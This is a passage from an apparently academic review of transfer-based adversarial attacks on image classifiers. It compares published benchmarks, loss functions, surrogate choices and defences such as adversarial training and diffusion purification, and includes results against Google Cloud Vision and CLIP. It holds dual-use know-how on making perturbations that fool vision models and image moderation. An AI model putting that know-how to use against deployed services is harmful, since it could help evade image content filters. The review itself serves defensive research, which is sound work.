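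MBA's result suggests that the number of separately trained networks matters less than it seems. According to the table's caption, all attacks used the four CNNs, but Wang and colleagues describe MBA, LGV and a third attack, Ghost, as making variants of one surrogate. Ghost fools Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time, so it almost certainly did not use that network as a surrogate. If MBA also used only ResNet-50, attacking variants of that one network transferred better than attacking four different architectures.

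This seems to conflict with the theory of Yao and colleagues (2025), which predicts that near-copies of one network help less than independent ones. But MBA fine-tunes its surrogate before sampling, and DRA shows how much fine-tuning alone can achieve. Comparing MBA with an attack on a single network from its posterior would show how much the sampling adds.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) also tries to replace separate networks. Its ensemble consists of checkpoints, which are versions of one network saved during training. The hypothesis is that these checkpoints contain knowledge about the task itself, which other architectures share. An attacker who trains a surrogate can save checkpoints with almost no extra effort, but most published networks come with only the final version.

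The choice of surrogates can matter as well as their number. *TransferBench* (2025), a framework for testing ensemble attacks that also send a few queries to the victim, criticises earlier evaluations for neglecting this choice and leaving out robust victims, and questions whether the queries are needed. The Wang benchmark is similarly limited because its four surrogates are all CNNs. Plain averaging over them fools ViT only 32.2% of the time, and the benchmark doesn't test the effect of replacing one of them with a transformer.

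Yao and colleagues found that adding networks kept helping, but they used small networks and small images. On ImageNet, the Wang benchmark compares only one surrogate with four, so it doesn't show where the gain levels off. Each added surrogate also requires another gradient per step, which the attacker could use for another input copy instead. BSR, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, averages 64.4% on the same nine columns, 12 points more than plain averaging over four networks. Comparing one surrogate and 20 input copies with four surrogates and five copies each would show which makes better use of 20 gradients per step.

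## Where do transfer attacks fail?

Most of the success rates so far come from untargeted attacks on undefended networks. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averages 74.0% on the Wang benchmark's untargeted attacks but only 23.6% on its targeted ones, even with 300 steps instead of ten. Adversarial training stops nearly every attack crafted on an ordinary surrogate, whether targeted or not. Results on commercial services are harder to interpret because the tests are small and the services use their own labels.

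### Leaving one label and reaching another

Suppose a victim model gives a photograph raw scores of 8 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and −3 for "fire engine". An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 2 between "dog" and "wolf". A targeted attack aiming for "fire engine" has to close a gap of 11 with "dog" and also put "fire engine" ahead of "wolf" and the other 997 labels.

An untargeted attack on an image of a dog only has to weaken whatever supports the label "dog", and many different perturbations do that. A targeted attack has to add patterns that raise the victim model's score for a chosen class, such as "fire engine". Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the two as different mechanisms. In their account, untargeted success depends on how sensitive a network is to small changes, while targeted success requires the attack to learn a representation of the chosen class.

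BFA, which suppresses features that support the true label, has the highest average success rate of the untargeted feature attacks in the Wang benchmark, at 71.6%. When the attack must produce a chosen label, it averages 4.3%, and even its own surrogate model assigns that label in only 24.8% of cases.

In *On Success and Simplicity* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson observed that the perturbations from their targeted attack resembled the chosen class. They used this resemblance to make one perturbation for many photographs without any training images.

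### The logit loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson found that targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones to converge, but researchers had typically stopped them after 20 steps or fewer. DI's random resizing produced substantial targeted transfer by itself, while momentum or TI's blur alone made little difference.

They also changed the loss. Let z_t be the surrogate's raw score for the chosen label t, and p_t its probability. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_t, and its gradient with respect to z_t is p_t − 1. The logit loss is simply

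L = −z_t

and its gradient with respect to z_t is −1 at every step. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the surrogate becomes confident, so the attack stops improving, while the logit loss keeps it going.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign. With cross-entropy, the attack moves the image in the direction

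−∇L = (1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ qⱼ · ∇zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all other labels and qⱼ is label j's share of the remaining probability. Taking the sign removes the factor 1 − p_t, and so does the normalisation in MI-FGSM. The remaining difference is the sum. Cross-entropy pushes down the chosen label's strongest rivals on the surrogate, which may not be its strongest rivals on the victim.

Rounding could also matter, because at the usual numerical precision the software stores p_t as exactly 1 once the remaining probability falls below about 0.00000003. The chosen label's score then drops out of the gradient.

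*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the raw label scores (logits) during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target label's score and its lead over other labels rose quickly in the first few steps. With the logit loss, both kept rising, but so did the scores of other labels, which this loss does not suppress. The paper proposes rescaling the scores before computing cross-entropy. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that a newer form of rescaling outperforms the logit loss. In the Wang benchmark, the 2023 version shows no advantage over the logit loss, averaging 14.5% against 14.8%.

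The best loss also depends on the surrogate. Springer and colleagues compared losses using the same attack, run for 300 steps. On an ordinary ResNet-50, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 9.6% to 40.0%. On a surrogate trained to resist perturbations of Euclidean length 1, cross-entropy did better on seven of the eight CNN victims, including VGG-16 (69.3% against 62.4%), but the logit loss still did better on ViT and CLIP. Perhaps the robust surrogate rarely assigned a very high probability to the chosen label, which would remove much of cross-entropy's disadvantage.

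### Making the attack overcome interference

Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, argue that a targeted attack may rely on a few features that matter only to the surrogate. Their method, clean feature mixup (CFM), disturbs those features during the attack. The attacker first passes a batch of unaltered photographs through the surrogate and stores their features. In later passes, the software mixes stored features into those of each adversarial example:

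f′ = (1 − α) ⊙ f + α ⊙ f_clean

Here f is the adversarial example's features at one layer, and f_clean is the features of a photograph chosen at random from the batch. The share α is a random value between 0 and 0.75 that differs by channel. CFM mixes features only in the deeper layers, and on ImageNet each of these layers has a 10% chance of mixing in any one pass.

Suppose the attack has raised a channel that supports "fire engine" from 2 to 10. Averaging this with the clean photograph's value of 2 lowers it to 6. If another photograph with a value of 0 is used instead, the average is 5, and the mixing also adds features of that photograph's category elsewhere. An attack that depends on this channel alone may then fail on the surrogate, so the gradient points towards perturbations that also change other useful features.

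CFM needs one extra forward pass and no extra gradients. Byun and colleagues combined it with the logit loss, momentum, TI's blur and a variant of DI. The time per image rose from 3.29 to 3.72 seconds. The table shows average targeted success (%) on nine networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Without CFM | With CFM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 32.9 |

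CFM added 28 points with either surrogate, but the choice of surrogate made a difference of 39.

Mixing in features from other photographs accounts for part of the gain. In a test with a slightly robust surrogate and ten harder victim models, the full method's success rate averaged 61.9%. It fell to 55.7% when Byun and colleagues mixed in only each photograph's own clean features. Admix, which mixes other photographs into the pixels, averaged 37.0%.

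### Many local targets and disagreeing models

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposes adding patterns for the chosen label to many parts of the image at once. If the surrogate relies on a dog's head and the victim on the body, a "fire engine" pattern over the head may fool only the surrogate. Small patterns across the whole image are more likely to cover the regions the victim uses.

The paper also argues that ordinary targeted attacks depend on interactions between distant parts of the image, which earlier research had linked to poor transfer. Small local patterns should depend less on these interactions. A high success rate doesn't show which of the two arguments is right.

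M3D instead trains a generator. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) derive a bound on the attack's error on the victim. The bound depends mainly on the error on the surrogate models and on the largest disagreement among those models, so they train the generator to reduce both.

According to Wang and colleagues, M3D uses two classifiers during training. Suppose they give one altered photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for "fire engine", and another 0.6 and 0.6. Both average 0.6, but M3D favours the second because the classifiers agree. This should help most when the victim differs from the two classifiers in much the same way as they differ from each other.

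### How the targeted attacks compare

The table shows targeted success rates (%) from the Wang benchmark. "Undefended" is the average over the seven undefended networks other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | Designed for | Overall | Undefended | HGD | AT | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | Targeted | 14.8 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CFM | Targeted | 37.7 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
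| Everywhere | Targeted | 41.3 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| M3D | Targeted | 46.8 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| BSR | Untargeted | 23.6 | 27.0 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2T | Untargeted | 56.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

L2T, which learns combinations of input changes and was built for untargeted use, equals or beats Everywhere in all 13 columns of Wang and colleagues' table, although they call Everywhere the state of the art on nearly all victim models. The four input attacks designed for targeted use average 20.7% in the table, while four of the others (STM, DeCoWA, L2T and BSR) average 30.4%, although Wang and colleagues write that the targeted designs generally outperform the rest.

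L2T may lead partly because it uses more copies of the input per step. Even so, its result suggests that patterns of the target class transfer better when they still work after many changes to the image.

The logit row is probably too low. The attack produces the chosen label on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, whereas Byun and colleagues reached 98.9% on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, DI, TI and momentum. The CFM results also differ between the two studies. Byun and colleagues report a higher figure than Wang and colleagues on VGG-16 (84.7% versus 54.2%) but a lower one on ViT (4.3% versus 21.6%). Different ResNet-50 weights could produce this pattern.

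Averaging several surrogates helps much less when the attacker chooses the label. The plain ensemble fooled the four transformers 32% to 68% of the time in the untargeted test, but none of them more than 0.9% of the time in the targeted test. SASD-WS does better, with a targeted success rate of 42.2% overall. It retrains the surrogate to flatten its loss, then rescales the weights to imitate an ensemble of smaller networks.

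Nearly every targeted attack fails against the adversarially trained classifier. Apart from OPS, no attack in the targeted tables succeeds on more than three of the 1,000 photographs (0.3%). HGD offers far less protection. L2T's targeted attacks succeed against it more often than against most of the undefended networks.

OPS has a reported success rate of 45.2% against the adversarially trained classifier. It averages 47.9% over the five defences but only 23.7% over the seven undefended networks, the reverse of the usual pattern. The result could be genuine, since OPS averages gradients over very noisy copies of the image, which may favour coarse patterns that robust networks respond to. It could also come from an error or a different surrogate. The figures need a check against the benchmark's code and a repeat run before anyone relies on them.

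### What adversarial training stops

In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

the mean over training images of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum over perturbations δ represents an attack on each training image. The network learns to rely less on patterns that a perturbation of size ε can change.

The protection depends on the norm and on ε. Byun and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist only perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1. CFM made it return the attacker's chosen label in 75.5% of cases. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 16/255 has a length of about 24, so the network faced far larger changes than it was trained to resist.

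The next table shows the victim models' error rates, in per cent, in Zhao and colleagues' tests of untargeted attacks. The first row shows errors on unaltered photographs. The AT model was trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, and the AT2 model against perturbations of Euclidean length 3.

| Attack | NRP | DiffPure | AT | AT2 | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 4.6 |
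| PGD | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 61.2 | 48.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.4 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| PI (pre-gradient) | 93.3 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| DI | 81.4 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 62.3 | 85.5 |
| RFA, slightly robust surrogate | 34.8 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 67.6 | 93.9 |
| RFA, more robust surrogate | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 87.3 | 62.7 |
| GAP | 2.0 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| CDA | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 | 73.2 | 98.1 |
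| GAPF | 14.3 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 67.7 | 99.3 |

AT mislabels 22.2% of the photographs even when they are unaltered. Most attacks have a success rate of 22% to 26% against it, so they add at most about four percentage points, and PGD adds nothing.

RFA with the more robust surrogate is the exception, raising AT's error rate to 62.0%. That surrogate, like AT, was trained against changes of up to 8/255. The slightly robust surrogate, trained against perturbations of length 0.1, gives an error rate of only 24.8%, but it fools the ordinary DenseNet-121 99.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the more robust one. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence can't tell which surrogate to use. An ensemble of the two might do well on both kinds of victim, but the Zhao evaluation doesn't include one.

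Targeted attacks follow a similar pattern. Springer and colleagues attacked five networks that had been trained against perturbations of length 3, using larger perturbations than that. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The near-zero scores in the Wang benchmark therefore show that ordinary surrogates fail against adversarially trained networks. A robust surrogate might do much better, and running L2T on one would test this.

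The RFA attack succeeded against adversarially trained models, but it used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 those models were trained to resist. Its success therefore doesn't show that adversarial training fails within the 8/255 limit.

### Why the purifiers fail on different attacks

NRP and DiffPure both clean the image before classification. NRP was trained on images altered by a feature attack. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, so it needs no adversarial images to train.

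The defences NRP and DiffPure have opposite weaknesses in the Zhao evaluation. CDA succeeds 3.9% of the time against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure, while PGD succeeds 78.9% of the time against NRP and 13.1% against DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the frequency of the perturbations. They say NRP was trained on coarse, object-like perturbations and removes them well, but does worse on fine ones. They say DiffPure adds fine-grained noise, so it removes fine perturbations but leaves coarse ones.

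Suppose DiffPure adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 48 grey levels. A perturbation that alternates between +16 and −16 from pixel to pixel is hard to distinguish from that noise. A perturbation of +16 throughout a block of 16 by 16 pixels is easier to distinguish, because averaging over the block's 256 pixels reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 3 but leaves the +16 unchanged. The diffusion model may therefore keep this coarse change as part of the picture.

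NRP also seems to depend on the perturbations it was trained on. With NRP, the classifier mislabels 9.8% of unaltered photographs but only 3.9% of those altered by CDA and 2.0% of those altered by GAP. Perhaps NRP removes genuine detail when a photograph contains no familiar perturbation.

Other results fit the frequency explanation less well. GAP, another generator, also makes perturbations that Zhao and colleagues call coarse, but it raises DiffPure's error rate only to 16.8%, less than MI-FGSM does. MI-FGSM and PI produce similar-looking perturbations, yet against NRP, MI-FGSM succeeds 49.4% of the time and PI succeeds 93.3% of the time.

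The Wang benchmark reverses the main result. With the same budget of 16/255, CDA succeeds 70.8% of the time against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure. The two evaluations may differ in their surrogates, the generator's training or the defences' settings. Until someone explains the reversal, we can't safely say that NRP stops generative attacks in general.

An experimenter could test the frequency explanation by using the DCT to split perturbations from several attacks into coarse and fine parts. They would scale both parts to the same energy, add each separately to the photograph, and run the resulting images through both purifiers. If frequency is the cause, the coarse parts should succeed against DiffPure and the fine parts against NRP, whichever attack produced them. Retraining NRP on fine perturbations would show whether its weakness comes from its training data.

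Zhao and colleagues found that DiffPure makes fewer errors than adversarial training under 18 of the 25 attacks and versions they list, including PGD, but fails badly under a few others. A developer who tests it only with ordinary gradient attacks would miss these failures. They conclude more broadly that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, because earlier white-box tests had ranked it above adversarial training, but their results don't support a claim that broad.

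Simple preprocessing defends much less well in the same evaluation. One method limits each colour value to a few levels, another swaps some pixels with their neighbours, and a third randomly resizes and pads the image. PGD succeeds at least 98.2% of the time against each of the three, but only 79.6% of the time against DenseNet-121. These defences probably protect the surrogate ResNet-50 itself, which would make the test close to a white-box attack.

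### Training against public surrogates

*PubDef* is a defense designed for attackers who download a public model to use as the surrogate. It trains a network on adversarial examples made on such models, which is a narrower task than resisting every perturbation within a limit. Tests used 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, the network classified 62% of images correctly under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images.

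PubDef looks much weaker in the Zhao evaluation, where DI succeeds against it 85.5% of the time and GAPF 99.3%. However, that evaluation used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 used in PubDef's development, so its results are compatible with PubDef's original claim. Running the newer attacks at 4/255 would show whether that claim still holds. An attacker who trains a private surrogate would also fall outside PubDef's assumptions, even with a small perturbation.

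### Google Cloud Vision and CLIP

Mao and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on several commercial image services, but Zhao and colleagues later pointed out that the study covered only methods published before 2017. Zhao and colleagues sent Google Cloud Vision 100 altered photographs per attack and counted a success whenever the service's top label differed from the one it gave the original.

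Plain PGD changed the label for 55% of the photographs and GAPF for 94%. With 100 photographs, the standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 5.0 percentage points for PGD

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) ≈ 2.4 percentage points for GAPF

The 95% intervals are about 45% to 64% for PGD and 88% to 97% for GAPF, so sampling error can't explain GAPF's lead. But DI, at 65%, is only 10 percentage points above PGD, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points if each attack used its own random sample. The test can't reliably rank the many attacks that score between 59% and 68%.

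A changed label is also weak evidence that the service made a mistake. Google Cloud Vision uses its own labels rather than ImageNet's, and several of them may correctly describe the same photograph. If its top label changed from "dog" to "mammal", the attack would count as a success even though both labels are correct. A small, harmless alteration could also swap the order of two labels with nearly equal scores.

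A better test would include photographs with random noise of the same strength, to show how often the label changes without an attack. People who don't know which attack produced each image could judge whether the new label is wrong. A targeted test would be stricter still, because a harmless change is unlikely to produce the label the attacker chose. Zhao, Liu and Larson attacked the same service in their study of targeted transfer.

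CLIP, which was trained on photographs with captions, gives some indication of how well attacks transfer to a victim that wasn't trained on ImageNet labels. It classifies a photograph by finding the label text whose encoding is closest to the photograph's. Springer and colleagues attacked it using three different losses. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CLIP gave the attacker's chosen label in at most 0.4% of cases. With a surrogate trained to resist perturbations of length 1, it did so in 12.4% to 26.7% of cases, depending on the loss. Changing the surrogate therefore made a far larger difference than changing the loss, but even the best combination failed on almost three quarters of the photographs.

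## Can the published rankings be trusted?

Among the attacks tested in both studies on undefended networks, the Zhao evaluation and the Wang benchmark rank the generators CDA and GAPF near the top and I-FGSM at the bottom. They rank the attacks in between in almost unrelated orders, partly because a ranking depends on choices such as how many gradients each attack may compute and which of the victim's errors count as successes.

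### Four benchmarks side by side

Li and colleagues call their benchmark TA-Bench, and Jin and colleagues call theirs TAA-Bench. The table compares both with the two sources that most of the figures cited so far come from.

| | TA-Bench | TAA-Bench | Zhao evaluation | Wang benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Over 30 | 10 | 23 and a PGD baseline | Over 100 |
| Surrogates | Drawn from 25 models | Drawn from 10 CNNs | Mainly ResNet-50 | Mainly ResNet-50 |
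| Victims | Drawn from the same 25 | Drawn from the same 10 | 4 undefended networks, 11 defences | 8 undefended networks, 5 defences |
| Images | ImageNet | None specified | 5,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible |
| Budget and steps | 8/255 | None specified | 16/255, some tests at 8/255; 10 or 50 steps | 16/255; 10 steps, or 300 if targeted |
| Main conclusion | Some methods need fairer and more thorough tests | No ranking | DI beats later input attacks when all use equal copies | Many later attacks do not beat older ones |

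TAA-Bench is a code library, and its paper reports no success rates. A researcher chooses an attack and a network in a configuration file and runs the test. All ten networks are versions of Inception or ResNet, four of them adversarially trained, so the library as published cannot test whether an attack transfers to a transformer. Jin and colleagues also left out attacks with many settings because results for those attacks are hard to reproduce.

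TA-Bench has the widest choice of surrogates. This matters because a ranking found on one surrogate may not hold on another. For example, SIA beat BSR with ResNet-18 as the surrogate but lost to it with ResNet-50. But TA-Bench uses half the usual perturbation budget, so its success rates are not comparable with those from the two later studies.

The Wang benchmark, from February 2026, is the newest of the four. TransferBench (2025) covers a different problem, because its attackers also send queries to the victim model.

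### How far do the two largest studies agree?

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. The calculation below uses 17 attacks that appear in both studies: I-FGSM, MI, NI, DI, TI, SI, variance tuning, Admix, ILA, FIA, NAA, SGM, LinBP, IAA, DSM, CDA and GAPF.

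The Wang benchmark and the Zhao evaluation rank the same 17 attacks differently. The correlation between their rankings is 0.20 for success on ViT (Σd² = 649) and 0.31 on Inception-v3. This weak agreement comes from the two generators and I-FGSM. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.4 on ViT and −0.2 on Inception-v3. With only 14 attacks left, these negative values could arise by chance, so they don't show that the studies systematically contradict each other. But a reader still cannot use one study's order to predict the other's. On ViT, for example, Admix ranks 3rd in the Wang benchmark and 16th in the Zhao evaluation, while FIA ranks 16th and 3rd, respectively.

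The studies partly address different questions. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core technique, while Wang and colleagues ran most attacks on top of MI-FGSM and give the other settings in their code. Testing the reduced version helps show whether a technique such as mixing in another photograph works, but choosing a finished attack requires results for the complete version. Other differences between the studies, such as the choice of layer for FIA, may be unrelated to either question.

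Rankings in the papers that introduce new attacks are even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the original papers for the 23 attacks in their study and judged that only about half of the comparisons were fair. None of the papers compared more than 11 attacks, and none included a statistical analysis. For example, the TI paper did not compare TI directly with DI, an earlier attack of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues found that TI was consistently weaker than DI.

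### What an average hides

The averages in the Wang benchmark include each attack's success rate on the surrogate, which can make a lead look smaller than it is. FGSM leads I-FGSM by 30.3% to 27.7% in the printed averages, but by 28.7% to 21.7% without the surrogate. The other gradient attacks all fool the surrogate at least 95.5% of the time, so leaving it out hardly changes their order.

Counting ResNet-50 in the average has a larger effect on the comparison among attacks that modify the surrogate. IAA has full access to ResNet-50, attacks it directly and fools it every time. MTA trains its own surrogate and fools ResNet-50 68.7% of the time. IAA has the higher printed average, 48.1% against 47.0%, because that average includes ResNet-50. On the other 12 models, MTA averages 45.2% and IAA 43.7%.

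Two attacks can also have the same average but do better on different kinds of victim. SSA and LLTA both average 68.7%. LLTA, which varies both the input and the weight of the surrogate's skip connections, does better on the three CNNs other than ResNet-50 (91.8% against 86.1%), while SSA does better on the four transformers (67.8% against 62.7%). Which attack ranks higher therefore depends on how many victims of each kind the benchmark includes.

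Small differences between attacks may be due to chance. Every attack alters the same 1,000 photographs, so the standard error of the difference between two success rates depends on q, the share of photographs on which only one of the two attacks succeeds. When the two rates are close, the standard error is about √(q/1000), which is 1.0 percentage point if q is 10%. On ViT, NI-FGSM succeeds 15.4% of the time and MI-FGSM 14.5%, a difference of only 0.9 points, so this column alone could not establish that looking ahead helps.

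Random choices within an attack also make its results vary. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests, the seven attacks that make random choices had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.3 points. A published one-point lead for a new input attack is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless its inventors repeated the experiment.

### Errors the victim made before the attack

A victim that mislabels many unaltered photographs gives every attack a high score. Let c be the victim's error rate on unaltered photographs and s the error rate after the attack. If every photograph that was wrong before stays wrong, the share of correctly labelled photographs that the attack spoils is

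(s − c) / (1 − c)

In the Zhao evaluation, the adversarially trained network AT mislabels 22.2% of the photographs before any attack (c = 22.2%). MI-FGSM's score of 22.6% therefore means that it made AT mislabel about 0.5% of the photographs that AT had labelled correctly. PGD scores 22.1%, slightly below c, which can happen because a perturbation sometimes corrects an error. FD, another adversarially trained network, mislabels 18.6% of the photographs both before and after PGD.

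The AT victim in the Wang benchmark is a different network, by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). Wang and colleagues do not report its error rate on unaltered photographs, but nearly every untargeted attack scores between 38% and 51% against it, including I-FGSM, which barely transfers to anything else. The simplest explanation is that AT mislabels somewhat under 40% of the photographs without any attack.

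The exact value of c greatly affects how the scores compare. If c is 38%, MI-FGSM's score of 40.6% means that it made the classifier mislabel 4% of the photographs it would otherwise have labelled correctly. MEF's 47.6% becomes 15%, and OPS's 60.9% becomes 37%. MEF's printed score against adversarial training is only slightly higher than MI-FGSM's, but on this assumption MEF causes almost four times as many new errors.

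Randomised smoothing probably has the same problem. No untargeted attack scores below 26.2% against it, and most weak ones score between 26% and 29%. If both minimum scores consist of errors made before the attack, they add about five points to every average in the untargeted tables. This doesn't change the order of the attacks, but it makes weak ones look stronger and relative improvements look smaller.

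Zhao and colleagues avoided this on their four CNNs by using only photographs that all four labelled correctly, but such photographs may be harder to attack than typical ones. They also report the error rate on unaltered images, so readers can make the correction themselves.

### What the scores cost

The best-scoring attacks in the Wang benchmark tend to compute many gradients. The next table lists the number of gradients per image for a ten-step attack, using settings from the papers that introduced or tested the attacks. N is the number of sampled neighbours, and K is the number of sampled combinations of operations.

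| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Average in the Wang benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 38.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 or 21 | 200 or 210 | 52.7 |
| SSA | 20 | 200 | 68.7 |
| L2T | At least K | At least 10K | 76.4 |
| MEF | About N | About 10N | 77.5 |
| OPS, default | 26 | 260 | |
| OPS, larger settings | 101 or 901 | 1,010 or 9,010 | 91.2 at an unstated setting |

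SSA's lead over VMI-FGSM is the best supported result here, because they are the only pair with closely matched published settings. There is no such support for the order of L2T, MEF and OPS, for the order of the other gradient attacks that average over samples, for most of the input ranking, or for the comparison of four surrogates with one. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and ask future papers to report the computation each attack needs, but they leave it out of their own tables.

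The Zhao evaluation equalises computation only within some families. Its three momentum attacks compute 10 gradients each, and its five input attacks compute 250 each. Attacks with a modified surrogate compute about 50, in addition to any training. These numbers suit comparisons within each family, but they are little help in judging whether FIA, with about 80 gradients, uses computing time better than DI, with 250.

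A fairer comparison would give every attack the same maximum number of gradients and let each one divide them between steps and copies, or stop early, using settings chosen on networks that are not among the victims. Requiring every attack to use the same number of steps and copies would be unfair. With 200 gradients, BSR could take 10 steps with 20 copies or 50 steps with four, and the better split may differ from SSA's. MI-FGSM could take 200 steps, but it would probably transfer worse than after 10.

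The compute used for training needs to be reported separately from the compute used per image. DRA attacks an image with ten gradients, but only after the attacker has fine-tuned the surrogate. A generator computes no gradients during the attack, but it has to be trained first. The attack that uses the least total compute for 100 photographs may therefore not be the one that uses the least for a million.

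### Steps, weights and file formats

Zhao and colleagues gave the momentum attacks 10 steps and the other iterative attacks 50, because those converged more slowly. The Wang benchmark runs them all for 10 steps, which probably puts the slower attacks at a disadvantage, although the added momentum may speed them up.

The pretrained weights may matter more. With the same budget, number of steps and surrogate architecture, MI-FGSM fools Inception-v3 37.4% of the time in the Wang benchmark and 55.8% in the Zhao evaluation, and the gap on ViT is similar. Counting images that were already misclassified before the attack would raise Wang's figures, so it cannot explain why they are lower.

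If Wang and colleagues used the newer, more robust weights they recommend and the other team used older ones, that could account for much of the gap. However, Springer and colleagues found that slight adversarial training of the surrogate makes attacks transfer better. Robustness from data augmentation would have to have the opposite effect, unless the newer victims are simply harder to fool. Running MI-FGSM with every pairing of old and new surrogates and victims would settle this and take little compute.

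Wang and colleagues advise using the torchvision library's "DEFAULT" setting, which loads whichever weights the library's developers currently recommend. A benchmark's results can therefore change even if the attack stays the same, so researchers should name the exact weights as well as the architecture.

Saving the image usually matters less, as long as the format is lossless. For example, a PNG file stores a pixel change of 9.6 as 10. With steps of 1.6, the rounding error is at most 0.4, which is small compared with a budget of 16 but large compared with a budget of 1.

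JPEG, unlike PNG, discards some image information, although Wang and colleagues mention both as suitable formats. It applies the DCT to small blocks and rounds the coefficients, usually more coarsely for fine patterns. Saving an adversarial image as JPEG therefore acts like a weak defence, removing more of a fine perturbation than of a coarse one. It can also push pixel values beyond the budget. In a benchmark that mixes the two formats, an attack's score would depend on how well it survives compression as well as how well it transfers.

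### Equal budgets, unequal appearance

A maximum-norm budget limits the largest change but doesn't determine how visible the perturbation is. All attacks in the table had a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals using several measures. LPIPS compares the features that AlexNet, an early CNN, computes for both images, and is 0 for identical images. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. ΔE is the average colour difference, adjusted for human perception.

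| Attack | Success on ViT (%) | LPIPS | SSIM | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.2 | 0.175 | 0.714 | 0.66 |
| DI | 36.9 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.67 |
| MI-FGSM | 31.4 | 0.290 | 0.576 | 0.90 |
| RFA, more robust surrogate | 73.3 | 0.226 | 0.751 | 0.91 |
| GAPF | 72.5 | 0.250 | 0.641 | 0.85 |
| CDA | 82.1 | 0.337 | 0.605 | 1.02 |
| BIA | 50.3 | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.88 |

Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that stealth and transfer tend to conflict, but the conflict is not inevitable. On the three measures in the table, DI's images differ from the originals about as much as PGD's do, yet DI transfers much better. BIA's images have the worst LPIPS and SSIM of the seven attacks, yet BIA transfers less well to ViT than GAPF does.

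Choosing a different measure also changes the ranking. RFA's images have the best SSIM of all the attacks tested, including PGD, but their ΔE is among the worst. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high SSIM to RFA's smooth perturbations, which leave the structure of the photograph intact. A paper could therefore make an attack's changes seem hard to notice by reporting only the most favourable measure.

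Comparing attacks at equal visibility might reverse some rankings. At a budget of 8/255, CDA has an LPIPS of 0.103 and succeeds on ViT in 15.9% of cases. Linear interpolation between its results at 8/255 and 16/255 suggests that it would succeed in about 57% of cases at an LPIPS of 0.250, where GAPF succeeds in 72.5%. CDA's lead of almost 10 points would then become a deficit of about 15. This estimate is rough because the true relationship may not be linear. Testing CDA at two or three budgets in between would give a reliable answer.

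The Wang benchmark does not report how visible its attacks are. Its input attacks use momentum, and Zhao and colleagues found momentum attacks much more visible than PGD. They also warn that combining more attacks makes the images less stealthy. The Wang benchmark's version of DI may therefore be much easier to see than the one in the table above.

In the user study by Zhao and colleagues, the ten graduate students chose the higher-quality image in each pair or called the two similar. The 3,000 pairs came from ten photographs and covered every combination of the 24 attacks. The generators did worst, in line with the measures.

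The study used ten photographs for any two attacks, which is enough to separate generators from the rest but not to rank similar attacks reliably. An image could also lose most of these comparisons and still go unnoticed by a moderator looking through uploaded photographs. The students saw two altered images side by side and knew that both came from attacks, whereas a moderator sees one image at a time and has no original to compare it with.

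### Comparing attacks from different families

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to compare attacks within a family and to test separately how well attacks from different families combine, because the methods aren't mutually exclusive. An attacker can use BSR's shuffled blocks and SGM's modified backward pass in the same step, so it may be pointless to ask which is better.

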